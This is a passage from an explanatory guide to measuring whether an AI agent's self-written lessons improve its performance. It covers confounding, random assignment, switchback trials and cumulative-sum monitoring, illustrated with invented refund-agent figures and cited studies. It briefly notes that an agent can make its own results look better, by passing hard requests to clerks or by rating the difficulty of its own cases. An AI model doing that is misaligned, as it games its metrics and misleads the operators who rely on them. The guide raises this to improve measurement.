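Some deployment records are too short to show whether lessons help. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) tested a forecasting agent that wrote notes about its errors after each week. Its average error in the second week was 176 with the notes and 172 without them. In the third week it was 60 with them and 93 without. The comparison was fair because both versions forecast the same weeks, but two weeks of results can't show whether the notes had begun to work or just happened to suit the third week. The refund shop would have the same problem if it judged a new store after two weeks.

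A gradual introduction causes a different problem, because an interrupted time series needs a clear boundary between before and after. Lopez Bernal and colleagues allow for a slow roll-out if the operator knows when it began and ended and can model it as a change of slope. If the refund agent starts with an empty store and adds one or two useful lessons a week, its success rate will rise so slowly that the operator can't distinguish the rise from an ordinary change in the trend using the regression. Staggered starts or a comparison agent are then the only realistic options.

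Deployment records are most misleading when an update follows bad results. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* notes that governments often pass reforms after a shocking incident, and that several take effect at about the same time. Similarly, after a terrible week, a shop's manager might tell the agent to rewrite its lessons, assign two more clerks to difficult cases and ask the supplier for a newer base model. If the success rate recovers the next week, nobody can tell which change helped. It might have recovered without any of them, because an unusually bad week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. A long baseline shows how unusual the bad week was, but it can't separate the effects of changes that began together.

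Starting during a good period can also distort the estimate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counted the changes that four software projects made around the time they adopted a coding agent called OpenHands. The total rose from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 afterwards, and the increase began in the first month after adoption, following a flat or nearly inactive period. The agent may not have caused this sharp rise, since a team may well adopt an agent because it is about to begin a burst of work, and the paper warns against reading its simple before-and-after counts as effects. The refund shop can avoid both problems by fixing the date for a new store or batch several weeks ahead and keeping to it whether the weeks in between go well or badly.

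## Separating the effect of lessons from other causes

Fixing a start date in advance doesn't stop other things from changing in the same weeks. A *confounder* is something that influences both the lessons in use and the results, and so can pass for an effect of the lessons. In a before-and-after comparison, anything that changed at about the same time as the lessons can mislead in the same way. The refund agent has these rival causes to rule out:

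| Rival cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The base model or a tool changed | Many types of request move on the same day, or answers get longer or shorter | Rerun an old snapshot on fixed tasks |
| The mix of tasks changed | The total moves, but the rate for each type stays put or moves the other way | Compare at a fixed mix |
| Customers learned to phrase requests | Returning customers do better and first-time customers don't | Compare first-time customers, or replay old messages |
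| The season changed | An agent without lessons moves in the same way | Use a comparison series |
| Clerks repaired the agent's work | Clerks' time per request rises along with success | Score the agent's action before the repair |
| The agent wrote the lesson after a failure | Failed tasks recover without the lesson too | Retry with and without it |
| The lesson comes up in hard cases | Requests that trigger it went badly before it existed | Compare like with like, or withhold it at random |

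### A base model that changes under the same name

Most operators rent their base model from a supplier, who can change it. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, the March version was right 84.0% of the time and the June version 51.1%. The June version labeled nearly all the numbers composite, and half of them were prime, so its accuracy was only slightly above chance.

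In the same test, an instruction to think step by step added 24.4 points in March but only 0.1 in June, because the newer version no longer followed it. Lessons are also written instructions, so they can stop working when the version changes, even if no one edits them.

An operator could have avoided that change by requesting the March version by its date, but a fixed version name is not a complete safeguard. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 hosted models from ten suppliers. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its most likely next tokens. These vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared each run of 24 answers with the next 24 and flagged only large jumps. They found 37 suspected changes across seven suppliers, and none in OpenAI's 19 models. No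 supplier confirmed a particular change, and the method can't tell a new model from new hardware. The average was 0.86 suspected changes per model per year. At that rate, a 24-week record like the refund shop's would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

Hourly checks of this kind would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the hosted models that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities the checks require. For the rest, the length of the agent's answers is a cheap substitute. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, recommends tracking answer length because software error alarms don't go off when a model changes. In the prime-number test, GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to four.

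Faults can have the same effect as updates. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4's answers from 5 August to 4 September 2025, including for customers who called the model directly. In the spring of 2026, the trouble lay in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes to its programming agent:

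- From 4 March to 7 April, the agent reasoned with medium effort by default instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for an hour.
- From 16 to 20 April, a new instruction told the agent to keep its messages short, which hurt its programming.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic's own tests did not reproduce the problems at first. If an operator had switched on lessons in Claude Code in early March, the lessons would have seemed to make the agent worse, and whatever lessons it wrote around 20 April would have seemed to restore its performance.

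The operator can check for this by restoring a snapshot from before the suspected date and rerunning it on tasks with recorded results. The snapshot's lessons haven't changed, so a clear drop in its score must have another cause. Running the snapshot again with its lessons turned off shows whether they still help under the new conditions.

### A different mix of tasks

Suppose the refund agent's results look like this (invented figures, like all of the agent's):

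| | Share in March | Success in March | Share in June | Success in June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 50% | 90% | 75% | 88% |
| Hard requests | 50% | 50% | 25% | 46% |
| All requests | 100% | 70% | 100% | 77.5% |

The agent got worse at both kinds of request, yet its overall success rate rose by 7.5 points because more of the requests were easy. *Standardisation* removes the effect of the mix by applying June's success rates to March's shares:

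standardised rate = 0.50 × 88% + 0.50 × 46% = 67%

With the old mix of requests, the agent lost 3 points, and the easier mix added 10.5. With 6,000 requests in each month, the loss has a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be noise. The operator could also apply both months' rates to June's shares, in which case the agent would have fallen from 80% to 77.5%, a loss of 2.5 points. Both calculations are valid, but the operator should pick one before seeing the results.

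The difficulty ratings in the task log make this possible if they are fine enough. If the most complicated hard requests disappeared in June, a calculation with only two difficulty levels would miss the change. The agent can also make its own mix of requests easier by handing the hardest ones to clerks, so the calculation has to include every request that arrived.

Bob, an AI agent that blogs about its own operation, gives an example of confounding in *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (2026). In each session, Bob uses either Claude Code or gptme to connect a base model to its tools. Claude Code sessions had an average grade of 0.615 and gptme sessions 0.553, and an automatic selection routine had begun sending most of the work to Claude Code. But 63% of the Claude Code sessions in the breakdown ran on Opus, a more capable model, while gptme mostly ran on cheap models. Among sessions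 that ran on Sonnet, gptme averaged 0.588 and Claude Code 0.555. Sonnet is the only model class in which both appear, so the reversal depends on a single comparison.

### Customers, clerks and the season

A customer service agent's success rate can rise because its customers learn to write better requests. For example, a small business that returns ten items a month soon learns to put the order number and the reason in the first line of its message. If the success rate rises from 70% to 80% for returning customers but only from 70% to 71% for new ones, the customers have probably learned more than the agent has. Replaying old first messages to the current agent would separate the two effects, because those messages stay the same.

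Romitelli (2026), in *Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory*, describes a related problem in his own system. Users who know which document to ask for are also more likely to finish the task without it, so their skill makes the document look more useful than it is. Collecting more sessions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce this bias.

Clerks can raise the agent's score without meaning to. If a clerk corrects a wrong refund before the customer notices, nobody reopens the case, and it counts as a success. Scoring the refund the agent paid, not the final outcome, prevents this. A clerk may also rewrite a confusing invoice template, which makes every bundle return easier afterward. The log of individual requests won't show this change, so the shop also needs a dated list of changes to its forms, prices and policies. The best check for seasonal effects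 is the comparison agent from the analysis of deployment records.

### Failures that recover without help

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. It fails about 40, writes a lesson after each failure, and then retries those 40. It will pass about 24 of them even if the lessons are blank, because it still has a 60% chance of passing each one.

This is *regression to the mean*. A group chosen for its bad results includes many cases that were merely unlucky, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad the next time. The operator doesn't see the opposite change because nobody retries the 60 tasks that passed. About 24 of those would fail if retried, and the total number of passes would still be 60.

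The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks differ. If half of them have a 90% chance of success and half have a 30% chance, the agent again fails about 40, but only about 15 of those pass on a second try, because most of the failures are on the hard tasks. The operator should therefore measure the recovery by retrying the failed tasks both with and without the new lessons. If 30 pass with the lessons and 24 pass without them, the lessons account for six of the 30 passes.

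### Lessons that come up in hard cases

Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so a useful drug can look deadly in hospital records. Epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. Lessons have the same problem because the agent retrieves them when a case calls for them. Here are 1,000 requests to the refund agent, sorted by whether it retrieved its lesson on disputed discounts:

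| | With the lesson | Success | Without the lesson | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 100 | 92% | 400 | 90% |
| Hard requests | 400 | 58% | 100 | 50% |
| All requests | 500 | 64.8% | 500 | 82.0% |

Comparing requests within each level of difficulty, which is called *stratification*, shows that the lesson adds two points on easy requests and eight on hard ones. Half of all requests are easy, so the average effect is (2 + 8) / 2, or five points. Without stratification, the lesson appears to lower the score by 17 points, but only because the agent retrieves it mostly for hard requests.

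### An agent with 145 lessons

Bob's lessons are a good test of these ideas. In *What Actually Works in Agent Self-Improvement*, Bob reports on about 4,400 sessions over ten months, with 145 lessons triggered automatically by certain keywords. Bob ranks the lessons as its most effective means of self-improvement and argues that they compound because each one prevents a class of failure "permanently".

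The post does not compare its sessions with sessions that ran without lessons. Even the number of sessions was reconstructed by adding about 3,100 conversation logs from one program to 1,316 recorded starts of another. The latest 20 sessions contained no failures, but that could happen by luck even if the true failure rate were as high as 14%.

Recording a lesson also doesn't guarantee a permanent effect, because the lesson may not come up when it applies. Bob's *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (2026) describes a check of 147 active lessons, 61 of which had not come up in two weeks. Most of these had not been relevant in that time, but six should have come up and didn't because their keywords failed to match.

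Bob has also tried to measure each lesson's effect by comparing the average score of sessions where the lesson came up with the average score of the other sessions. *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful* reports that in March 2026 this comparison made 16 lessons look harmful over 577 sessions. Most of them came up when Bob was reacting to a problem, such as a failed software check, and such sessions scored lower anyway. Bob's *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (2026) reports that sessions with a lesson on resolving merge conflicts (incompatible edits to the same file) scored 0.203 lower than others. But the lesson's keywords are the error messages that a conflict produces, so the lesson came up only after a conflict had occurred.

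That diagnosis is convincing. Bob's software tends to show lessons with good scores more often, so it could stop showing the conflict lesson just when Bob needs it. Bob suggests setting a minimum probability for showing lessons like that one.

The later analyses are less even-handed. In *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2* (2026), Bob sorted 23 apparently harmful lessons and set 21 aside. Ten no longer existed, four helped choose a strategy for complex work, three came up in over 80% of sessions, and four came up mainly in difficult kinds of session. These are reasons to doubt that the lessons did harm, but they don't show that the lessons were harmless. Someone may have deleted a lesson because it did harm, and a bad lesson that comes up in nearly every session does more damage than a rare one. By 20 April, an analysis that compared 2,058 sessions within categories of work listed 31 helpful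 lessons and no harmful ones.

The gains from lessons that seemed helpful could also have had other causes. In the March analysis, a lesson on finding other work when a task is blocked had the largest gain, 0.305. In Bob's later analysis, reported in *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* (2026), sessions with that lesson still averaged higher than the others (0.453 against 0.342), but within the same category of work the lesson's effect was −0.021. A lesson on checking web pages went from a gain of 0.249 in March to a loss of 0.08 in April, when it was one of the two lessons left on the harmful list. The phrase "commit message" triggers another apparently helpful lesson. Programmers use that phrase when they save finished work, so productive sessions may trigger the lesson, just as troubled ones trigger the lesson on conflicts.

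Bob has run direct tests too, on small sets of simulated programming tasks with all lessons on or off:

| Test in 2026 | Passed with lessons | Passed without |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April, first test | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| 7 April, second test | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| 8 April, two reruns of the second test | 15 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| 1 May, a stronger base model | 30 of 32 | 29 of 32 |

The first result, in *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* (2026), surprised Bob. The second led to a post announcing a 33% improvement, which Bob retracted a day later in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026). The two versions had different results on three tasks, and the one with lessons did better on all three. If lessons made no difference, three such differences would all favour the same version a quarter of the time.

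Across all the tests, the agent passed 61 of 67 attempts with lessons and 57 of 67 without. The gap is six points with a margin of error of roughly 11, so the lessons may help substantially or not at all. The base model could also already do most of the tasks. In the May test described in Bob's *The 3% Problem* (2026), resolving a merge conflict was one of two tasks that the agent passed only with its lessons. That was a single run, but the result is the opposite of the pattern in the live records, which fits the diagnosis of confounding by indication.

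### Adjusting only for what came first

To measure the conflict lesson more fairly, Bob proposes adjusting for whether a session involved a conflict. This can go wrong, because a conflict happens during the session and other lessons may prevent it. Suppose the refund agent has a lesson on explaining how it calculated a refund, which prevents disputes (invented figures):

| | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
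|---|---|---|
| Requests that led to a dispute | 40, of which 10 succeeded | 10, of which 2 succeeded |
| Requests that did not | 60, of which 54 succeeded | 90, of which 81 succeeded |
| All | 64 of 100 | 83 of 100 |

The lesson raises the overall success rate by 19 points because it reduces the share of requests that are disputed. The success rate falls from 25% to 20% within disputed requests and stays at 90% within the rest. An operator who adjusted for disputes would conclude that the lesson was useless, because the adjustment removes the gain from having fewer disputes.

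The safe rule is to adjust only for facts fixed before the attempt, such as the type of order, the customer's first message and the difficulty rating. This excludes the number of steps the agent took, any question to a clerk and the customer's mood at the end. When a lesson comes up halfway through a task, the cutoff is instead the moment it comes up, so the operator can compare cases that had reached the same point.

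Sessions that used a lesson may have no comparison group. If keyword matching retrieves the conflict lesson in every session with a conflict message, no session has the conflict without the lesson, and no statistical adjustment can make up for that. Any sessions where the matching failed would probably be unusual in other ways.

### Negative controls

Some confounders are not in the log. A *negative control* can reveal them by looking for an effect where the lesson can't have had one. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains the definition that Lipsitch and colleagues gave in 2010. A negative-control outcome is a result that the treatment can't cause, and a negative-control exposure is something that resembles the treatment but can't cause the result being studied. Either one is informative only if it shares the suspected bias with the comparison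 the researcher cares about.

*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* recounts a well-known example from flu vaccination. Vaccinated older people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated ones during the flu season, but the gap was almost the same before the season began. The vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a similar check, which uses infections in the first ten days after a COVID-19 vaccination, before the vaccine could have worked.

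The refund shop can use the method from the flu example by running a lesson's trigger over requests from before the lesson existed. Suppose that in April the requests that would have triggered it succeeded 66% of the time and all others 82%. In June, with the lesson in use, the figures are 69% and 82%. The gap shrank from 16 points to 13, so if nothing else changed the gap, the lesson raised success on those requests by about three points. Comparing only the June figures would make the lesson appear to lower success by 13 points.

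A second version uses dummy lessons. The operator writes 40 triggers similar to those of real lessons, attaches no text to them, and logs when each would have come up. Their true effect is zero, so any apparent effects show how large the bias and noise are. If the dummies appear to lower success by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 8, a real lesson that appears to lower it by 13 is not unusual. Bots and colleagues describe a similar method in drug research that recalibrated the test of significance using 37 negative controls in one application and 67 in another.

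A negative control that shows no effect does not prove that the comparison is fair. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, explains that two biases can cancel out and leave an apparent effect of zero. A control can also suggest a bias that isn't there, for instance if the shop measures the control outcome badly. Bots and colleagues advise researchers to write down beforehand what they will count as a null result.

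### Random assignment of live requests

The strongest remedy is to let chance decide which customers get the agent with its lessons. A coin toss takes no account of difficulty, season or the customer's skill, so on average the two groups are alike in all of them, including the ones nobody thought of. The shop could set it up as follows:

1. Before the agent reads a request, the shop's software assigns the customer at random to the full agent or the lessons-off version. A customer who writes again gets the same version.
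2. Both versions search the lesson store using the customer's first message, but the lessons-off version doesn't see what the search finds.
3. The graders don't know which version handled a case.
4. The shop compares all the cases assigned to each version, including those that a clerk took over.
5. It calculates the result once, on a date fixed in advance.

The 95% margin of error for the difference is

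1.96 × √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where p is the success rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests. In four weeks the agent handles 5,600 requests. With a success rate near 70%, it makes a large difference how the shop divides them:

| Share without lessons | Requests without and with lessons | Margin of error | True gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 560 and 5,040 | ±4.0 points | 5.7 points |
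| 50% | 2,800 and 2,800 | ±2.4 points | 3.4 points |

Small trials are therefore of little use. Romitelli found that his system would judge a change to an agent's memory after five sessions in each group, then close the test permanently. With so few sessions, only five successes to none would count as significant. He calculates that detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% takes about 194 sessions per group. The standard formula gives about twice that, 390, and about 1,560 for a rise from 50% to 55%.

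The search in step 2 makes the test more sensitive because it lets the shop compare only the requests that matched a lesson. Suppose lessons match 40% of requests and raise success on those by 10 points. Over all requests, the gain is 4 points with a margin of 2.4 for an even split. Over the matched requests alone, the gain is 10 points with a margin of about 3.8, which is much stronger evidence. This comparison is fair because the first message was the same whichever version the customer got.

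The shop can also randomise single lessons, for example by hiding each matching lesson one time in ten. Bob calls random withholding the cleanest fix for the analysis of lessons, but he proposes basing the probability of withholding a lesson on how well it seems to be working. A fixed probability is better for measurement because, as Romitelli points out, the simple difference between the groups is biased when the results so far determine how much data each group receives.

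Bob has used random assignment for a different question, whether more background material helps. *Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* (2026) describes a few lines of code that give less material to a random 30% of the sessions on one model. At about ten control sessions a day, detecting a rise in productive sessions from 50% to 60% would take about four weeks, though Bob expected a clean comparison within a few days.

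Random assignment doesn't correct a bad grader's errors, and it works only if the two versions don't affect each other. Both versions of the refund agent hand difficult cases to the same clerks. If the lessons-off version hands over more of them, the queue grows for both versions, and the comparison understates the benefit of the lessons. The lesson store can also change during the trial, because the nightly revision uses new cases. To measure the effect of the current store, the shop should freeze it for the four weeks and save any new lessons for later.

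### Alternating periods

When the versions can't be kept apart, the shop can switch all customers back and forth between them, which researchers call a *switchback* experiment. Because only one version runs at a time, a longer queue at the clerks' desk affects only the version that caused it, as long as the queue clears before the next switch.

Over 28 days, the shop could run each day of the week twice with lessons and twice without, in random order. Each side would get 2,800 requests, the same as in an even split, but the result would be less precise because some days are harder than others. If the true success rate varies between days with a standard deviation of 3 points, the margin of error grows from 2.4 points to about 3.4. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) notes that precision depends on the number of assignments, and the shop would make only 28.

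The main danger is *carry-over*, in which one period's treatment affects later results. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) traces the first formal discussion of carry-over to Cochran in 1939. If the lessons-off version leaves 30 unsettled cases on Monday evening, the clerks will be slow on Tuesday, which will worsen the results of the version with lessons. A case that runs over midnight could be handled by both versions, so each case should stay with the version that began it.

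Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, studied systems where carry-over effects fade quickly. Even there, halving the error of a standard design takes an experiment about eight times as long, compared with four times without carry-over. Discarding the data from a "burn-in period" just after each switch removes most of that loss. The refund shop might leave out each morning's requests, if the clerks clear the previous day's queue by noon.

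*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists strong carry-over, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems among the situations unsuitable for this design. An agent that rewrites its lessons every night changes rapidly, so here too the shop should freeze the lesson store first.

### The cost of withholding lessons

If the lessons work, withholding them for a trial causes extra failures. *Leave-One-Out Analysis*, another of Bob's posts, describes this as deliberately making some sessions worse to measure the effect. Suppose the lessons raise the refund agent's success rate by four percentage points. Over four weeks, withholding them from 10% of requests would cause about 22 extra failures, and withholding them from half would cause about 112.

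The smaller share also causes fewer extra failures for the same precision, but it takes longer. To reach a margin of 2.4 points, a 10% share needs about 11 weeks and causes about 62 extra failures. That may suit a shop whose lessons change little. If the lessons change a lot in 11 weeks, the shop would have to keep using an outdated version to finish the trial, and the four-week split is probably the better choice.

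If the lessons do harm, the customers served without them are better off, and the trial protects everyone else from further failures. As with a temporary withdrawal, lessons that prevent serious errors, such as the rule about identity checks, should stay in both versions. The trial then measures the value of the other lessons.

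## Detecting a regression while the agent is in use

A four-week trial can show how much lessons help on average, but a bad lesson written tonight can cause wrong refunds tomorrow morning. Catching it requires continuously checking live results. Public health agencies have long run such checks for disease outbreaks and drug side effects. They estimate how many cases to expect if nothing is wrong, and investigate when the excess is too large to attribute to chance. Such an excess is called a *signal*, and it does not yet establish a cause.

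### What monitoring could have shown about Harold Shipman

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered more than 200 of his patients before his arrest in 1998. *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests* (Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues, 2003) re-examines the deaths of his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997, using a test that adds up the evidence year by year and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. The alarm would have come in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the source of the data and the expected death rate used for comparison. The choice of expected rate can therefore matter as much as the choice of test.

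Even the 1985 alarm was possible only in theory, because nobody had death rates for individual doctors. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes a later study that applied a similar method to 1,009 family doctors, using records from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, set off the alarm. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, and most alarms may have innocent explanations.

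### Working out the expected count

Many European public health institutes use the Farrington method to decide how many cases to expect. Allévius and Höhle (2017), in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, explain the steps:

1. Collect counts from the same season in earlier years. For January, these might be the counts from October to April in each of the last three years.
2. Fit a curve to them, with a trend over time if the data clearly support one.
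3. Fit it again with less weight on unusually high counts, so that past outbreaks don't raise the expected number.
4. Calculate an upper limit for the current count, and raise an alarm if the count exceeds it.

In its simplest form, the limit is

limit = μ + 3 × √(φμ + v)

where μ is the expected count, φ is how many times more the counts vary than pure chance would make them, and v is the uncertainty in μ itself. For one strain of meningococcal disease in Germany, the limit for January 2008 was 21.1 cases. There were 13, so the method raised no alarm.

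Suppose the refund shop expects 40 complaints a week about wrong amounts (its figures are still invented), with φ = 1.5 and v = 9. The limit is 65. An operator who allowed only for pure chance would set it at 59 and would investigate needlessly after a week with 62 complaints.

The shop doesn't have three years of records from its agent, though the clerks' old records may show the seasonal pattern. A simpler method, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, sets the alarm threshold at the average of the last seven days plus three standard deviations. Allévius and Höhle show that a standard deviation estimated from seven days is so uncertain that the false-alarm rate is 1.55% a day instead of the expected 0.13%, or about once every two months instead of once every two years. If the daily counts are only ones and twos, the rate can be nearly 10%.

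Both methods rely only on what people report. In disease surveillance, a spike in reported cases may just mean that doctors are testing more patients. A lack of complaints can mislead the shop too, because a customer who receives the same refund twice has little reason to write in. The shop has to check its payment records to count double refunds.

No detection method combines high sensitivity with few false alarms. *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks* reports that an improved Farrington method gave few false alarms but missed most simulated outbreaks. The methods that caught most outbreaks gave so many false alarms that they could overwhelm the people investigating them.

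### The cumulative sum chart

With weekly counts, a fault that starts on Monday may go unnoticed until Sunday. Woodall and Steiner note in *Debate* that pooling results over time can likewise delay the discovery that a surgeon's results have changed. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, instead updates after every case.

Suppose that customers normally reopen 10% of the refund agent's cases, which the shop accepts, and that it would consider 15% unacceptable. Each closed case is evidence for one rate or the other. A reopened case is 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.5 times as likely at the bad rate. A case that stays closed is 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.944 times as likely. The combined evidence is the product of these ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

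- Each reopened case adds ln(1.5) = 0.405.
- Each other case subtracts 0.057, because ln(0.944) = −0.057.

The chart starts at zero and never goes below it:

X(t) = max(0, X(t−1) + score of case t)

If the first case stays closed, the second is reopened, the third stays closed and the fourth is reopened, the chart's values are 0, 0.405, 0.348 and 0.753. The shop raises an alarm when the chart reaches a threshold, here 4. The outcomes since the chart was last at zero are then at least e⁴, or about 55, times as likely at the 15% reopening rate as at the 10% rate.

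The floor keeps earlier good results from offsetting later bad ones. At the 10% rate, the score falls by an average of 0.011 per case, so after a good month of 6,000 cases, a chart without the floor would be at about −65. If the agent then got worse, the chart would take almost four weeks of bad results to return to zero.

At a true rate of 15%, the average score per case is

0.15 × 0.405 − 0.85 × 0.057 = 0.0122

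Dividing 4 by 0.0122 gives roughly 330 cases, which is less than two days' work for the agent at 200 cases a day. The true average is lower, about 260 cases when the chart starts at its floor, because the chart can't fall below that level.

But customers have 14 days to reopen a case. If the shop waits that long before scoring each one, the alarm comes more than two weeks after the fault begins. The shop could instead count only cases reopened within three days. If those are 60% of all reopened cases, the acceptable and unacceptable rates become 6% and 9%. The chart then needs about 450 cases, but the alarm comes after five days instead of 15. This faster chart leaves out customers who take longer to complain, so the shop should run the 14-day chart as well.

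Quick measures, such as the length of the agent's answers or the number of steps it takes, might reveal a regression before accuracy does. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which tests monitors on long conversations, gives a useful standard for judging them. A measure counts as an early warning only if its alarm comes before the accuracy alarm in the same conversation, it stays within its intended false-alarm rate, and it does both across several models.

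### Choosing the threshold by simulation

The shop can find the false-alarm rate by simulating an agent that hasn't changed. A short program draws random cases, each with a 10% chance of being reopened, and runs the chart until it reaches the threshold. After 10,000 such runs, the average number of cases before a false alarm is clear. Repeating this at 15% shows how long detection takes. The results should be close to these:

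| Threshold | Average cases before a false alarm, at 10% | Average cases before detection, at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,800 (9 days) | 180 |
| 4 | 5,500 (27 days) | 260 |
| 5 | 16,000 (11 weeks) | 340 |
| 6 | 43,000 (7 months) | 420 |

Each extra point on the threshold cuts false alarms to about a third and delays detection by 80 cases, which is less than half a day. For this chart, 5 looks better than 4 unless investigating an alarm takes very little effort. These figures are averages, and individual runs vary a lot. With a threshold of 4, the chance of a false alarm in the first ten days is still about 30%.

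Independent random cases are also less clustered than real complaints, and clusters push the chart up. A better simulation draws whole days or weeks from the shop's records of a period when the agent worked normally. *KAISEN* (2026), which tests a CUSUM on hospital risk models, recommends no standard threshold for this reason. It advises fixing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, finding the matching threshold from normal data at the place of use, and repeating this when the population changes.

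### Adjusting the chart for difficulty

After Christmas, the agent gets harder requests, so customers reopen more cases even if its work is as good as before. Surgeons who take sicker patients have the same problem. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved it by making each patient's score depend on their risk of death, as estimated before the operation.

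Their data covered 6,994 heart operations at one British centre. A model based on the first two years put the risk of death at 2.5% for the safest patients and 86% for the most dangerous case. With such a range, no single pair of rates fits everyone, so the chart tests whether the *odds* of death have gone up by some factor R. (The odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) For a case with an expected failure rate of p, the scores are

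failure: ln(R / (1 − p + Rp))

success: ln(1 / (1 − p + Rp))

For the refund agent, a rise from 10% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.59. With that value of R, the scores are:

| Request | Expected to be reopened | Score if reopened | Score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4% | +0.44 | −0.02 |
| Average | 10% | +0.41 | −0.06 |
| Hard | 30% | +0.30 | −0.16 |

On the adjusted chart, a reopened easy case counts more against the agent than a reopened hard case, because it is more surprising, and a hard case that stays closed counts more in the agent's favor than an easy one. Suppose hard requests are normally 23% of the total and rise to 50% in January, which raises the overall reopening rate from 10% to 17% although the agent hasn't changed. The plain chart would probably raise an alarm within a day or so, while the adjusted chart would stay low.

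In the surgical data, 2.5% of trainee surgeons' patients died, compared with 6.6% overall, and an unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that the trainees were unusually good. The adjusted chart gave no such signal, because the trainees had been given the easier cases. For one experienced surgeon, the unadjusted chart signalled poor performance at the end of 1994, but the adjusted chart did not.

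With a threshold of 4.5, Steiner and colleagues' chart would give a false alarm about once in 9,600 operations, or every nine years. If the odds of death doubled, it would signal after an average of 215 operations. A chart that added up observed minus expected deaths, with the same false-alarm rate, would take an average of 485.

The adjustment depends on accurate risk estimates. Steiner and colleagues warn that a surgeon who judges some of the risk factors can exaggerate them, perhaps without meaning to, and so always seem to do better than expected. For the same reason, the refund agent shouldn't rate the difficulty of its own requests. If a new kind of difficult request appears that the intake rules don't cover, the chart will show the extra failures as a decline in the agent's performance.

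### Finding the lesson behind a failure

A CUSUM can show that something has gone wrong but not which of 300 lessons is responsible. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they search thousands of reports from doctors and patients, each naming a drug and a suspected side effect, for combinations worth investigating. They often use the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a side effect with the share for all other drugs. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed it on British data in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*.

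The retrieval log lets the shop do the same with lessons and failures. Suppose that over 50 days the agent handled 10,000 sessions:

| | Double refund | No double refund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used lesson L-112 | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Did not use it | 72 | 9,528 | 9,600 |

ratio = (12 / 400) / (72 / 9,600) = 3.0% / 0.75% = 4.0

The 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 7.3. According to a European Medicines Agency study description, one rule counts a combination as a statistical signal if the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. Lesson L-112 easily meets both conditions.

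The shop's ratio is more informative than the regulator's. Regulators usually don't know how many people took a drug without trouble, so they can only compare reports with other reports. The agent's log includes every session, successful or not, so 3.0% is an actual failure rate. But confounding by indication can still produce a ratio of 4 for a harmless lesson, for example if the agent retrieves it mainly when a payment has already failed once. The ratio also can't detect a harmful lesson that the agent uses in almost every session, because there are too few sessions without it for comparison.

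### When there are thousands of combinations

With 300 lessons and 20 types of failure, the shop has 6,000 pairs to check. Even if every lesson were harmless, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about 300 pairs.

Pairs with tiny counts cause many of the most dramatic ratios. Suppose another lesson came up in only ten sessions, one of which had a double refund. Overall, 84 of the 10,000 sessions had one, so the expected number for this lesson is 10 × 84 / 10,000 = 0.084. One double refund is 12 times the expected number, but it is only one case. *Shrinkage* pulls such ratios towards 1 by adding a small constant to both numbers. *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors*, a study of stomach medicines, uses 0.5:

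shrunk ratio = (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)

| Lesson | Observed | Expected | Plain ratio | Shrunk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-112 | 12 | 3.36 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Used in ten sessions | 1 | 0.084 | 11.9 | 2.6 |

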